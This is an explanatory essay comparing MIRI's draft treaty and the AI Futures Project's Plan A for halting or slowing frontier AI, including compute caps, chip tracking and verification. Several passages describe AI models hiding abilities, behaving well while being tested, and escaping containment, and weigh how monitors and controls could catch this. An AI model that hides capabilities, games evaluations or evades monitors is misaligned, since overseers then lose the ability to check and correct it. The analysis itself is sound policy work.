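Two prominent calls in 2026, a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and Dario Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", were about the speed of AI development. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate on how fast they advance, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, but that step would not limit how fast a company could train its next model. All three steps together would at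 most slow development.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, has suggested a slowdown that would be easier to measure. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gave one example, a rule that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development. Officials would not need to judge which research was dangerous. However, the 20% would allow more research every year as companies added chips and found better algorithms.

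### A ceiling on training

Scher and his three co-authors, all at MIRI, have drafted most of a treaty, with commentary. Each country would promise not to develop superintelligence or allow work that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the treaty would depend on limits on things that people can count.

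| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve, using only methods on an agreed list |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without permission |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

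These limits are well below the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 66 times the ceiling for a new model, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. They set it low to leave a margin for better algorithms. Companies could keep running their existing models. A technical body set up under the treaty could also make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, including some above the ceiling.

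The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Running continuously at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, the chips would perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so a cheat who stayed below the limit on chips would need that long for one prohibited training run. Countries would have 120 days to bring larger clusters into declared facilities, although private companies could still own them.

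The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and his colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but think it is unavoidable, because better algorithms can substitute for extra chips. They would restrict work on more capable general models and work that would make cheating harder to detect, but exempt most specialised AI. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

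The United States and China would join first and form the council that runs the treaty. Scher and his colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The council would therefore try to bring in nearly every other country, partly by barring members from selling AI chips to countries outside the treaty. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

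Since neither government is ready to sign such a treaty, one proposal is to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions later. Chip owners could also declare their clusters in stages. In one example, owners of clusters with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days to declare them, and those with more than 10,000 would have another 30 days. The largest facilities are the easiest to find, so inspectors could start with those before they could find the small ones. But the owners of small clusters would have longer to hide them.

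### A slowdown with two stops

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its proposal, Plan A, as a year-by-year story. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence to 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises a scenario in which an American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. The owners of large data centres declare their chips, and companies stop all new training but continue to run existing models. Most of the world joins by the end of the year. Research restarts in 2030 under common rules, and AI improves until it matches top human experts in every field in 2035. Developers then stop making it more capable until 2040, when regulators begin to loosen the rules and a careful advance to superintelligence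 resumes.

Most of Plan A is a slowdown, with one halt of up to a year at the start and another of about five years near the end. Between the halts, the two countries would raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount, according to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026). Scott Alexander wrote parts of Plan A but is not listed as an author, and his post gives only his own opinions.

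Plan A, by contrast, would require companies to publish almost everything about how they train their models, although conversations with customers would stay private. Outsiders could then notice unsafe methods, or check whether a company had secretly made its AI loyal to its chief executive. Rivals could copy any advance quickly, so companies would have less reason to hurry.

But a secret project could copy those advances too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that a secret project could use 38% of all progress if research were fully public, compared with 7% if companies and auditors protected it aggressively. Under the strictest secrecy, however, the wider world would learn almost nothing useful about safety. A government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm, so Plan A would get most of its progress from larger training runs.

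| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited work | Large training runs and research towards more capable general AI | All new training in 2029, then anything above a rising ceiling, then all further increases in capability from 2035 |
| Permitted work | Running existing models, small training runs, approved specialised AI | Running existing models and, from 2030, public research under supervision |
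| First members | United States and China | United States and China |
| Length | As long as necessary, possibly decades | Eleven years in the story, longer if safety problems remain |
| Condition for ending | Left for governments to negotiate | Enough confidence that AI is aligned |

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that slowing the Americans would slow the Chinese too. If he is right, the United States would lose less of its lead by stopping first than the seven-month average gap suggests. But if the Chinese government saw American companies slow down, it might decide it could wait before signing anything.

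### Why the limits are in FLOP, and how they go out of date

Scher and colleagues would rather limit an AI's capabilities than the compute used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Developers do know roughly how much compute a training run will need, and inspectors can check the plan against the chips. Compute has also driven much of the recent progress, so capping it should limit capabilities to some extent.

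Plan A caps capability, which is closer to what people fear, but developers have to train a model before they can test it, so they may not learn that it exceeds the cap until afterwards. A small overshoot might not matter much in 2031, but it could matter a great deal near the level of the best human experts, especially if the model could hide some of its abilities.

A ceiling on compute avoids that problem but has to be lowered repeatedly. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the 10²⁴ ceiling a year from now would be as capable as one trained today with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. After four years, it would match one trained today with 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-5 is estimated to have used, so a company could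 train a model about as capable as GPT-5 without breaking the treaty.

To hold capability steady, the council would have to lower the ceiling just as quickly. After four years the ceiling would be about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, barely above what the treaty now allows without permission. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about a fifth of one H100. Inspectors would then need to worry about ordinary computers. Scher and his colleagues are unsure whether governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to do so.

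This is their main reason for restricting research. Suppose the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from a factor of three to an illustrative factor of 1.3. It would then take 16 years, instead of just under four, for a legal training run to match GPT-5. Even imperfect restrictions could therefore gain a lot of time.

However, progress isn't steady. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven in one step, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another advance like that could make the ceiling far too high before the council had time to react. A method that did not rely on deep learning might need so little computation that the ceiling would not constrain it.

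Improvements to existing models cause a separate problem. No treaty could take back the weights that many developers have already published. Scher and his colleagues would limit further training of such a model to 10²³ FLOP, which for GPT-5 would be about 1/660 of the computation used to train it originally. That rules out large changes, but people can also get better results from a model without retraining it, by writing better instructions or giving it more time to work through a problem. OpenAI began doing the latter with its o-series models. Scher and his colleagues accept that this trend could weaken a treaty built around large training runs.

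How much a halt would stop therefore depends heavily on when it begins. The 2025 treaty proposal stated that the treaty would probably be enough if countries adopted it then. It also warned that once AI could do a large part of AI research, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research, though METR found that it still needed people for the most important stages, so the treaty may not be obsolete. But a halt that began now and left every existing model running would leave far more research capacity in place than the same halt would have in 2025.

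### Whether to stop before or after AI can do the research

The two designs differ most over whether AI should help solve the safety problem. MIRI would stop development before AI can automate AI research. Plan A would build AIs that can automate that research, keep them under heavy guard, and use them to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. This work is called alignment, and it tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend.

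*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's stages. Developers first set independently trained AIs to monitor one another, while teams of attackers keep testing the defences. They then use better training and better tools for looking inside models to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs do alignment research and eventually design systems that people can understand much better, or even prove safe.

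Kokotajlo thinks a decade of research by humans alone would probably not be enough to make it safe to end a halt. A billion expert-level AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people might need a few years, provided they were really trying to help. On this view, a halt at today's level of AI would prevent the research by AIs that could make it safe to resume development.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that researchers may learn little from studying the wrong kind of AI. Safety work done before the transformer was invented would have been mostly useless afterwards. A slowdown also lets developers accept what the essay calls a safety tax, which means using a less efficient method because it is easier to supervise. For example, many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which monitors can read. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers might be more efficient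 but much harder to check. Countries in a race would feel pressure to use it, but under a deal they could ban it and make up for the lost efficiency with more chips.

The essay's author puts the chance of a great future at 95% under a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A, 50% under a ten-year slowdown that relies on crude limits on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. Hamamoto reports lower estimates from Eli Lifland, another of the plan's authors, of 42% for Plan A and 10% for a race. Lifland's figure for Plan A is a median over the different ways governments might carry it out, whereas the 95% assumes good execution, which may explain part of the gap. Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers. His comparison also has no figure for an indefinite halt, the option a supporter of MIRI's treaty would most want to see included.

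Scher and colleagues reply that the first AIs able to do this research might not be aligned, and that developers might not get useful work out of them if they weren't. More capable AIs would have a better chance of solving the problem but would also be more dangerous to build.

The July attack on Hugging Face gives some support to MIRI's caution, because OpenAI failed to contain agents far less capable than the ones Plan A would rely on. But OpenAI had not turned on its monitoring system for those tests, and Plan A assumes much better security and several more years to develop it. Plan A also assumes that developers can safely hold AIs as clever as the best human experts for about five years, while MIRI's treaty assumes that people can solve the problem mostly without such AIs, or can maintain the halt until they do.

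### What a halt would cost

A halt would delay the benefits of more capable AI. Scher and his colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful capabilities and the United States' lead, and that it would hurt industry and financial markets. The exemption for medical technology would preserve some of these benefits. For example, a company could get permission to train a model that reads scans, but not a general scientific AI that might do more for medicine than all the specialised models together.

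They answer in part that people would keep the AI they already have. Kokotajlo thinks that AI frozen at its present level would still change the world about as much as the internet did, over 20 years or so. The main loss would then be future products. They also argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry.

Alexander thinks Plan A would delay very little that anyone wants. He expects it to bring cures for cancer by 2035, while an unrestricted race would probably end in catastrophe before then. In the story, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The only help Plan A would offer a leader who wanted a halt because of mass unemployment is a citizens' dividend for people who have lost their work.

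These replies all depend on superintelligence being close and dangerous. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi, who thinks it probably is close, says that people who disagree should not want anything like Plan A. If they are right, the deal might make matters worse. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal failed, the chips built during the slowdown could set off a capability explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

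Delay has its own risks. Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe and powerful AI might help prevent. He argues that as alignment research progresses, the danger from continuing AI development falls while the danger from everything else builds up, until waiting longer does more harm than good. He guesses that this point is decades away, not centuries.

Another objection is that a halt would give regulators too much power. Under MIRI's treaty, officials would read companies' training code and data, track chips and question researchers. Scher and his colleagues agree that a government could abuse these powers and suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and international control as safeguards. They think the alternative is worse, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology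 in the world.

Plan A's supporters make a more practical argument in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. An H100 costs $40,000, so anyone with an ordinary phone or laptop can be fairly sure there isn't one inside. That is reassuring for the first few years. But if algorithms kept improving, the computing power needed for dangerous AI would fall towards what people have at home, and regulators would have to choose between intruding much further and giving up. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but they require watching researchers, which *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* opposes.

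### When to start again, and who would decide

Neither design includes a test that an AI could pass to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions, including a record of several years in which researchers solved alignment problems, an established consensus that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Governments could add others, such as a plan for unemployment. These are sensible, but people could argue about almost all of them. For example, a good record with weaker models might not show that the same methods would work on a superintelligence.

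Kokotajlo explains that a simple test would be hard to design because a clever AI with the wrong goals might understand that it was being tested and behave well until it no longer needed to. Developers can learn from failures they can see, but they would see this one only when it was too late to fix. He therefore expects several stops during development, some long enough to throw out a design and start again.

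The pause in Plan A could continue indefinitely past the date it gives if the alignment problem remained unsolved, and Alexander would be willing to wait until 2100 if aligned AIs said they needed that long. In that case Plan A would look more like MIRI's treaty, except that the AIs in the guarded data centres would be far more capable. Plan A's restart would also be harder to undo. Hamamoto describes how, from 2040, people in the story hand over so much to AIs that they could no longer shut everything down if they wanted to.

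The longer a halt needs to last, the more likely it is to collapse too soon. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives this as a reason to prefer Plan A to an indefinite halt. It cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or getting significantly worse in its first ten years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance of surviving intact would be about 25% after 20 years and 12% after 30. Scher and his colleagues answer that nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the danger and still be too short, so governments should prepare for a long halt and end it early if they can.

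Someone would also have to make the decision. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes open research as the main way countries in Plan A would decide on their rules. But openness only gives everyone the same evidence. Suppose Chinese regulators approved a new training method as a safety improvement, while American regulators thought it mainly made the model more capable. Both could read all the code and still disagree, and Plan A has no global regulator to settle the dispute.

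Supporters of a halt expect the two sides to negotiate until their rules match. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials in constant contact, much as American and Soviet staff were during the Second World War, when the two countries worked closely without trusting each other. Such contact might be enough to settle routine disputes, but it is less convincing as a way to decide when to restart development, because a country that expected to benefit most from superintelligence would have a strong reason to find the evidence reassuring.

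MIRI's treaty has a clearer procedure. The council can act only if the United States and China agree, so either country could block a decision to lift the halt or tighten its limits. The head of the technical body could lower the ceiling in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless both countries approved. If one refused, the ceiling would return to its old level. As algorithms continued to improve, companies could legally train more capable models each year, even though no one had voted to end the halt.

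## Verifying that a rival has stopped

A government benefits from a ceiling on training only if it can check whether its rival is complying. Specialists call the inspected state the prover and the inspecting state the verifier. In a halt between the United States and China, each country would be both. The prover's task is difficult because it must show that nobody on its territory is training a prohibited model.

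Most proposals focus on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising places to check on frontier developers, since they can't do without it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from Oxford, adds that governments can control physical objects more easily than data or algorithms, and that AI chips greatly outperform other hardware for AI work.

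*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into three groups. Methods in the first group don't need the rival's permission, such as photographing its building sites from orbit or recruiting a spy there. The second group requires the rival to open its data centres, and the third requires it to accept special hardware in its chips or beside them.

Under a proposal from RAND, the verifier has to check that a state's declared chips produced the models and outputs the state claims, that those models pass any agreed tests, and that the data centre has no large unexplained use. The verifier also has to check that the state has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of undeclared chips. RAND's researchers think states could eventually do this with six largely independent layers of verification. Some layers use security features inside the chips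 or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

Layers of verification are much more reliable together if their failures are unrelated. If each of six layers missed a violation half the time and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But the failures would probably be related, since a government that can frighten its engineers into silence may also be able to tamper with the devices.

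### Declaring and counting chips

Each government would first require the owners of AI chips to report how many they have and where, and would keep a register of later sales and moves. Inspectors from the other country would then visit the data centres, count the chips, and put cameras on the racks and exits so that no chip could leave unnoticed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart think that countries could start these inspections immediately and have a register working within a year. They assume that the governments badly want an agreement.

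Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company has secretly moved 1.5% of the chips it declared at a site. If inspectors ask to see 200 chips picked at random from the company's list, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But this wouldn't reveal chips the company never declared.

That makes the starting list the weak point. Supporters of Plan A would compile it from the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Some of the necessary rules already exist. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to identify their customers, as part of a policy allowing certain chip sales to China. The Chip Security Act, which was going through Congress in April, aims to stop companies from diverting American chips to China, according to Chatham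 House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

Sales records are least useful for tracking smuggled chips, because smugglers can falsify them. The US Department of Justice has charged three people with using false documents to divert "massive quantities" of AI servers to China. Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen, and found that the armed forces were still acquiring restricted Nvidia chips years after the controls began. The trade involved 374 organisations, including shell companies and defence universities. But many of the procurement records named the Nvidia products and appeared on official military procurement sites, so even illegal trade can leave evidence that foreign analysts can read.

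Epoch AI's estimates of the number of smuggled chips span a wide range. Chinese cooperation would narrow that range, but Beijing may not know where all of these chips are either, and private owners who bought them illegally have a reason not to report them.

Inspectors could also check a chip's rough location without entering the building. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The party being inspected would reveal nothing more precise than that. However, anyone who extracted the key could use another computer to reply in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the key would stay secret if a major government had the chip and tried to extract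 it.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that new chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop. Replacing most of the older chips would take more than another year once production began. A quicker option is to seal each existing chip in a tamper-proof case with a small secure processor that could destroy the chip if anyone opened the case. They estimate that this would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. But technicians can only fit cases to chips that have already been located.

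### Watching the chip factories

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few specialised machines, notably those that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and again when they reach a data centre. Scher and Thiergart think tracking the machines as well would probably prevent secret production for years.

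Under Plan A, the two governments would order chip companies to sell only to licensed buyers, and both would send auditors to the factories. Scott Alexander calls this part easy in *Introducing Plan A* because so few companies are involved. It may be technically easy, but it would put Chinese auditors in Taiwanese factories and American auditors in the Chinese plants that Washington has spent years trying to hold back.

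The auditors would also have to inspect chip designs. If verification relied on security features in the chips, the country that made them could add a hidden flaw and later use it to deceive the monitors.

Factory monitoring begins only when the agreement does, so a government that expected a deal could stockpile chips during the negotiations, which might take a year or more. New production would make the hidden chips a shrinking share of the world's compute, but they would still work as well as before.

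### Looking for undeclared data centres

Intelligence agencies would do most of the searching for hidden sites. They can already use satellites, data on electricity grids, informants and hacking, and don't need a treaty to do so. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, building permits and company announcements give an incomplete picture of data-centre construction, and satellite images provide an independent check on them.

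Satellites work best on the very large sites that companies build when they have no reason to hide. Scher and Thiergart think a search might succeed if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. Smaller groups of chips could go unnoticed among the tens of thousands of ordinary data centres around the world, and from a distance an AI chip looks much like any other computer. They therefore recommend tracking the chips, with searching for buildings as a backup.

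The size below which a site can safely go unmonitored depends on whether scattered sites can train a model together. Alexander thinks this risk is small. The largest successful decentralised run so far used dedicated AI chips and reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, an effort no government could organise secretly.

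Companies have had little reason to spread training across many sites, because a single large site is cheaper. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state might still use a method that companies find expensive, since a government trying to hide a project might be willing to pay more. Scher and Thiergart consider groups of about 5,000 chips large enough to contribute to a prohibited run, while Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that scattered training will soon work almost as well as training in one place. Under either assumption, inspectors have to cover far more buildings than the ones that stand out in satellite photographs.

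### What a small gap in the count could hide

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander reports an estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. Suppose there are one million chips, each about as fast as an H100, and one government has hidden the other 1.5%, or 15,000 chips. Suppose also that each hidden chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that they all work on one training run without interruption.

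A chip at that speed performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 289,000 chip-days. The 15,000 hidden chips would finish it in about 19 days. The table shows the time for other gaps and for two other run sizes, MIRI's proposed ceiling for a new model and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5.

| Hidden share of one million chips | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Run of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-5) |
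|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1,000 chips) | 29 days | 289 days | 5.2 years |
| 0.5% (5,000 chips) | 6 days | 58 days | 1 year |
| 1.5% (15,000 chips) | 2 days | 19 days | 127 days |
| 5% (50,000 chips) | 14 hours | 6 days | 38 days |

Inspectors would have to find all but about 800 of the million chips to make the 10²⁵ run last a whole year. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a good system should make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would. Finding 98.5% of the chips makes the run take 67 times as long, and reaching 100 times would require finding 99%.

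The assumed speed is fairly cautious. MIRI's limit of 16 chips is based on a speed about 2.5 times higher, at which the 15,000 chips would finish in about eight days. Other assumptions in the example, however, make cheating look easier than it would be. The missing chips might belong to dozens of owners in several countries, some of whom merely failed to fill in a form. A government that controlled them all would have to connect them, replace those that failed, and supply perhaps 20 megawatts of electricity if each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts with its servers and cooling. It would also need skilled staff who could leave their ordinary work without anyone asking why.

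One successful training run would not produce superintelligence either. Developers carry out many experiments and failed runs for each model they release. A secret project would have to repeat this cycle for years, risking exposure whenever someone resigned or a supplier asked questions. It would also need chips to run each new model as well as to train the next one. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

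That calculation is for Plan A, in which legal projects keep advancing with far more compute than the secret one. Under MIRI's longer halt, a secret project should move more slowly because it could borrow fewer new ideas from legal research. But it would also need much less progress to take the lead, because legal projects would not be advancing.

Alexander concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection, but this seems to confuse China's chips with the world's. The AI Futures Project, as quoted by a reader in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of it. If China held a tenth of the world's compute, roughly its share of what has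 been added since 2022, hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding 14% of its own.

The range is an 80% interval, so it leaves some chance of a larger diversion, and it assumes that the American side carries out Plan A competently. The median estimate is a secret stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is less than 1% of the roughly 200 million in the world by early 2029 in the scenario, but at the speed assumed above, it could still complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in under five hours. The team says its members had differing intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

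### Checking what the known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that nobody is using them for prohibited training. One method, called compute accounting, resembles a financial audit. The operator records every job the chips run, and the inspectors confirm enough of those records to show that the remaining chip time is too little for a prohibited training run.

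A data centre with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, slightly more than a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs. If the verifier can confirm that 95% of them were used to serve customers, the remaining 15,000 are enough for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or half of MIRI's ceiling for a new model. If it can confirm only 90%, the rest is just enough to reach the ceiling. An unexplained 5% every month for a year would allow a run six times the ceiling, and a company with 20 such sites could try to combine their unexplained chip-days. Auditors would therefore have to keep a single tally of unexplained chip-days for the whole country over several years.

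The verifier could confirm a record by rerunning the job and comparing the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to do this with network taps, which copy the data travelling to and from the chips. The operator keeps the copied data but immediately gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of it. If the operator later changed the data, it would no longer match the fingerprint. The verifier then picks a few records at random, and a sealed computer repeats those jobs and reports whether they are what the operator claimed. The evidence can link each pass of data through a model to specific hardware and a specific time.

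This could work well for a company that only runs existing models. One estimate, made for a related idea called compartmentalisation, is that a model's answers can be reproduced exactly from the frozen model and about two megabytes of input for every million tokens (pieces of text). A large training run would exceed the permitted data or computation by a factor of at least a million, which would be hard to explain as an error.

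A cruder method, which requires no access to code, is to slow the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that answer customers' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. At the speed assumed above, one such group would need more than six years for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. But it could reach MIRI's ceiling for a new model in about seven and a half months, and the ceiling for further training of an existing model in just over three weeks. Limits as strict as MIRI's would therefore require an audit as well as slow connections. Slow connections would also become less effective if researchers found ways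 to train with less communication between chips.

Inspectors would find it harder to recognise training from outside signs such as power consumption, because the operator could disguise one kind of work as another. Scher and Thiergart think temporary access to the code would help, since inspectors could then learn which signs each kind of work normally produces on those chips.

None of the more ambitious systems is ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about the computations in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They give the five-year prospect a firm "yes", even though they deliberately make the problem difficult by assuming rapid algorithmic progress and rules that cover even secret military uses. Their scheme requires purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked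 and can use for confidential tests.

Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on network taps and secure verification computers, held while the hardware work was still at an early stage. Participants were deciding which parts already on the market to use for small demonstrations. Programmable network cards are easier to experiment with, while reconfigurable chips are easier to secure. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated the complete system yet, and a successful small demonstration would not establish whether the system could resist a government determined to defeat it.

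thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, is much less hopeful. An expert on AI workloads who advised the American government on chip export controls, he spent months looking for a technical way to prevent only the excessively risky uses of computing while preserving users' privacy and freedom. He concluded that there probably isn't one. This is a serious objection to any agreement that asks a device to recognise dangerous research. It has less force against a rule such as "no training above 10²⁴ FLOP", because the device then only has to help measure how much training took place. The price of the simpler rule is that it would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

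### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

The better an inspection is at proving compliance, the more it reveals. A single inspected building may hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' private data and software for planning military operations, and an inspector who can read the code can steal it. Even a register of chip locations would give a government considering sabotage a list of targets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security trade-off and treat it as the central political problem for some of the agreements they examine.

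An agreement could exempt military data centres, but each government would then suspect the other of moving its prohibited work there. Keeping large AI sites away from bases and weapons laboratories could help, because inspecting the AI sites would then not expose military work. The agreement would still need a rule for chips that the armed forces use.

The technical proposals are designed to let a verifier learn one agreed fact and nothing else. In the system with network taps, the raw records leave the prover's control only to enter the sealed computer, which can send out nothing but a report in a fixed format. The prover needs to know that this computer won't leak anything, and the verifier needs to know that its reports will be accurate, but neither is likely to trust a chip made by the other.

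*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way to verify without chips that both sides trust. Several different computers repeat the same calculation, and the two sides compare the results to detect a false answer from one machine. Guards and physical barriers keep the data from leaving. Both sides would need to trust only some simple analogue parts, which they can examine. Later, the system might use zero-knowledge proofs, mathematical methods for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, but these are not yet practical for the purpose.

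Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order". Participants in the workshop that Cankaya describes also identified a conflict between verification and ordinary security. The strictest standard for protecting a model from foreign spies may require encrypted network traffic, which would limit what inspectors could learn from a tap, though the participants discussed workarounds. An AI that both sides trusted could in principle read everything and report only "compliant" or "not compliant", but Scher and Thiergart think this depends on favourable developments in AI. Governments that had stopped because they distrusted AI would also have to trust one with the most sensitive job in the agreement.

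Plan A reduces the number of secrets instead. Companies would have to publish their training methods, so inspectors would gain nothing by learning them. This would protect the inspection system from accusations of spying on research, but only because the countries would already have given up the secrets. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that the United States would surrender its lead in algorithms and calls this a serious concession to China.

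### How long it would take and what it would cost

The estimates range from "now" to five years, mostly because they are for different things.

| Source | What would be ready | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections and cameras at declared data centres | Immediately |
| Scher and Thiergart | Secure location devices fitted to existing chips | Two to three years |
| *Introducing Plan A* | Technology to monitor activity in declared data centres | One to two years |
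| Harack and colleagues | Verification of rules about data-centre computations | A few years, with five assumed in their ratings |

Alexander's estimate of one to two years is the most optimistic for developing technology to check what the chips are doing, and he has recommended grants to organisations working on it. His estimate is for having the technology ready, whereas Harack and colleagues include installing it on a large scale and want it to work even under their pessimistic assumptions. If development took two years and installation another two, both estimates could be roughly right, but a government that signed an agreement after reading only Alexander's would wait much longer than it expected for dependable results.

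Scher and Thiergart also think that states could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to, although most of the methods in their report require years of research. States could send inspectors instead of waiting for that research. An inspector standing beside a rack of chips can learn things that a remote device would need years of development to measure reliably. In an emergency, companies could also switch off some data centres, because confirming that a building is using almost no electricity is much easier than confirming that it is doing only permitted work. But switching off chips would also stop uses of AI that the halt allows.

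Only Plan A's supporters give a clear estimate of what verification would cost. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre. He also estimates that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that their owners could declare. If these estimates are even roughly right, a government would have little reason to reject verification because of its cost, and would be much more concerned about who would get access to its data centres.

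### Monitoring research

A halt like MIRI's would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable, and chips are much less help in verifying that ban. Researchers can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a small computer. At the speed assumed above, the 16 chips that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring could complete an experiment of 10²¹ FLOP in about two days. No one could tell from the electricity bill whether the experiment was for a permitted medical model or a prohibited general one.

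Inspectors would have to rely mostly on people. They could interview researchers, visit laboratories, follow publications and track when well-known specialists stopped publishing or changed jobs. Whistleblower programmes could protect and reward anyone who reported a violation. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective against many kinds of cheating, and governments could introduce both quickly. Both methods would probably work best on a large project with many disaffected employees, and worst on a small team of loyal officials. They would also be harder to use in a country where people fear the security services, so the same rule might not give the two sides equal assurance.

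How much it matters that inspectors can't see some algorithmic research depends on whether new algorithms need large experiments. In the discussion of Plan A published by the AI Futures Project, one participant estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, limits on chips would also slow most of this research. Another participant thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI, in which case an agreement that covered only giant data centres would fail. He would restrict the sharing of advanced research, require security clearances, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

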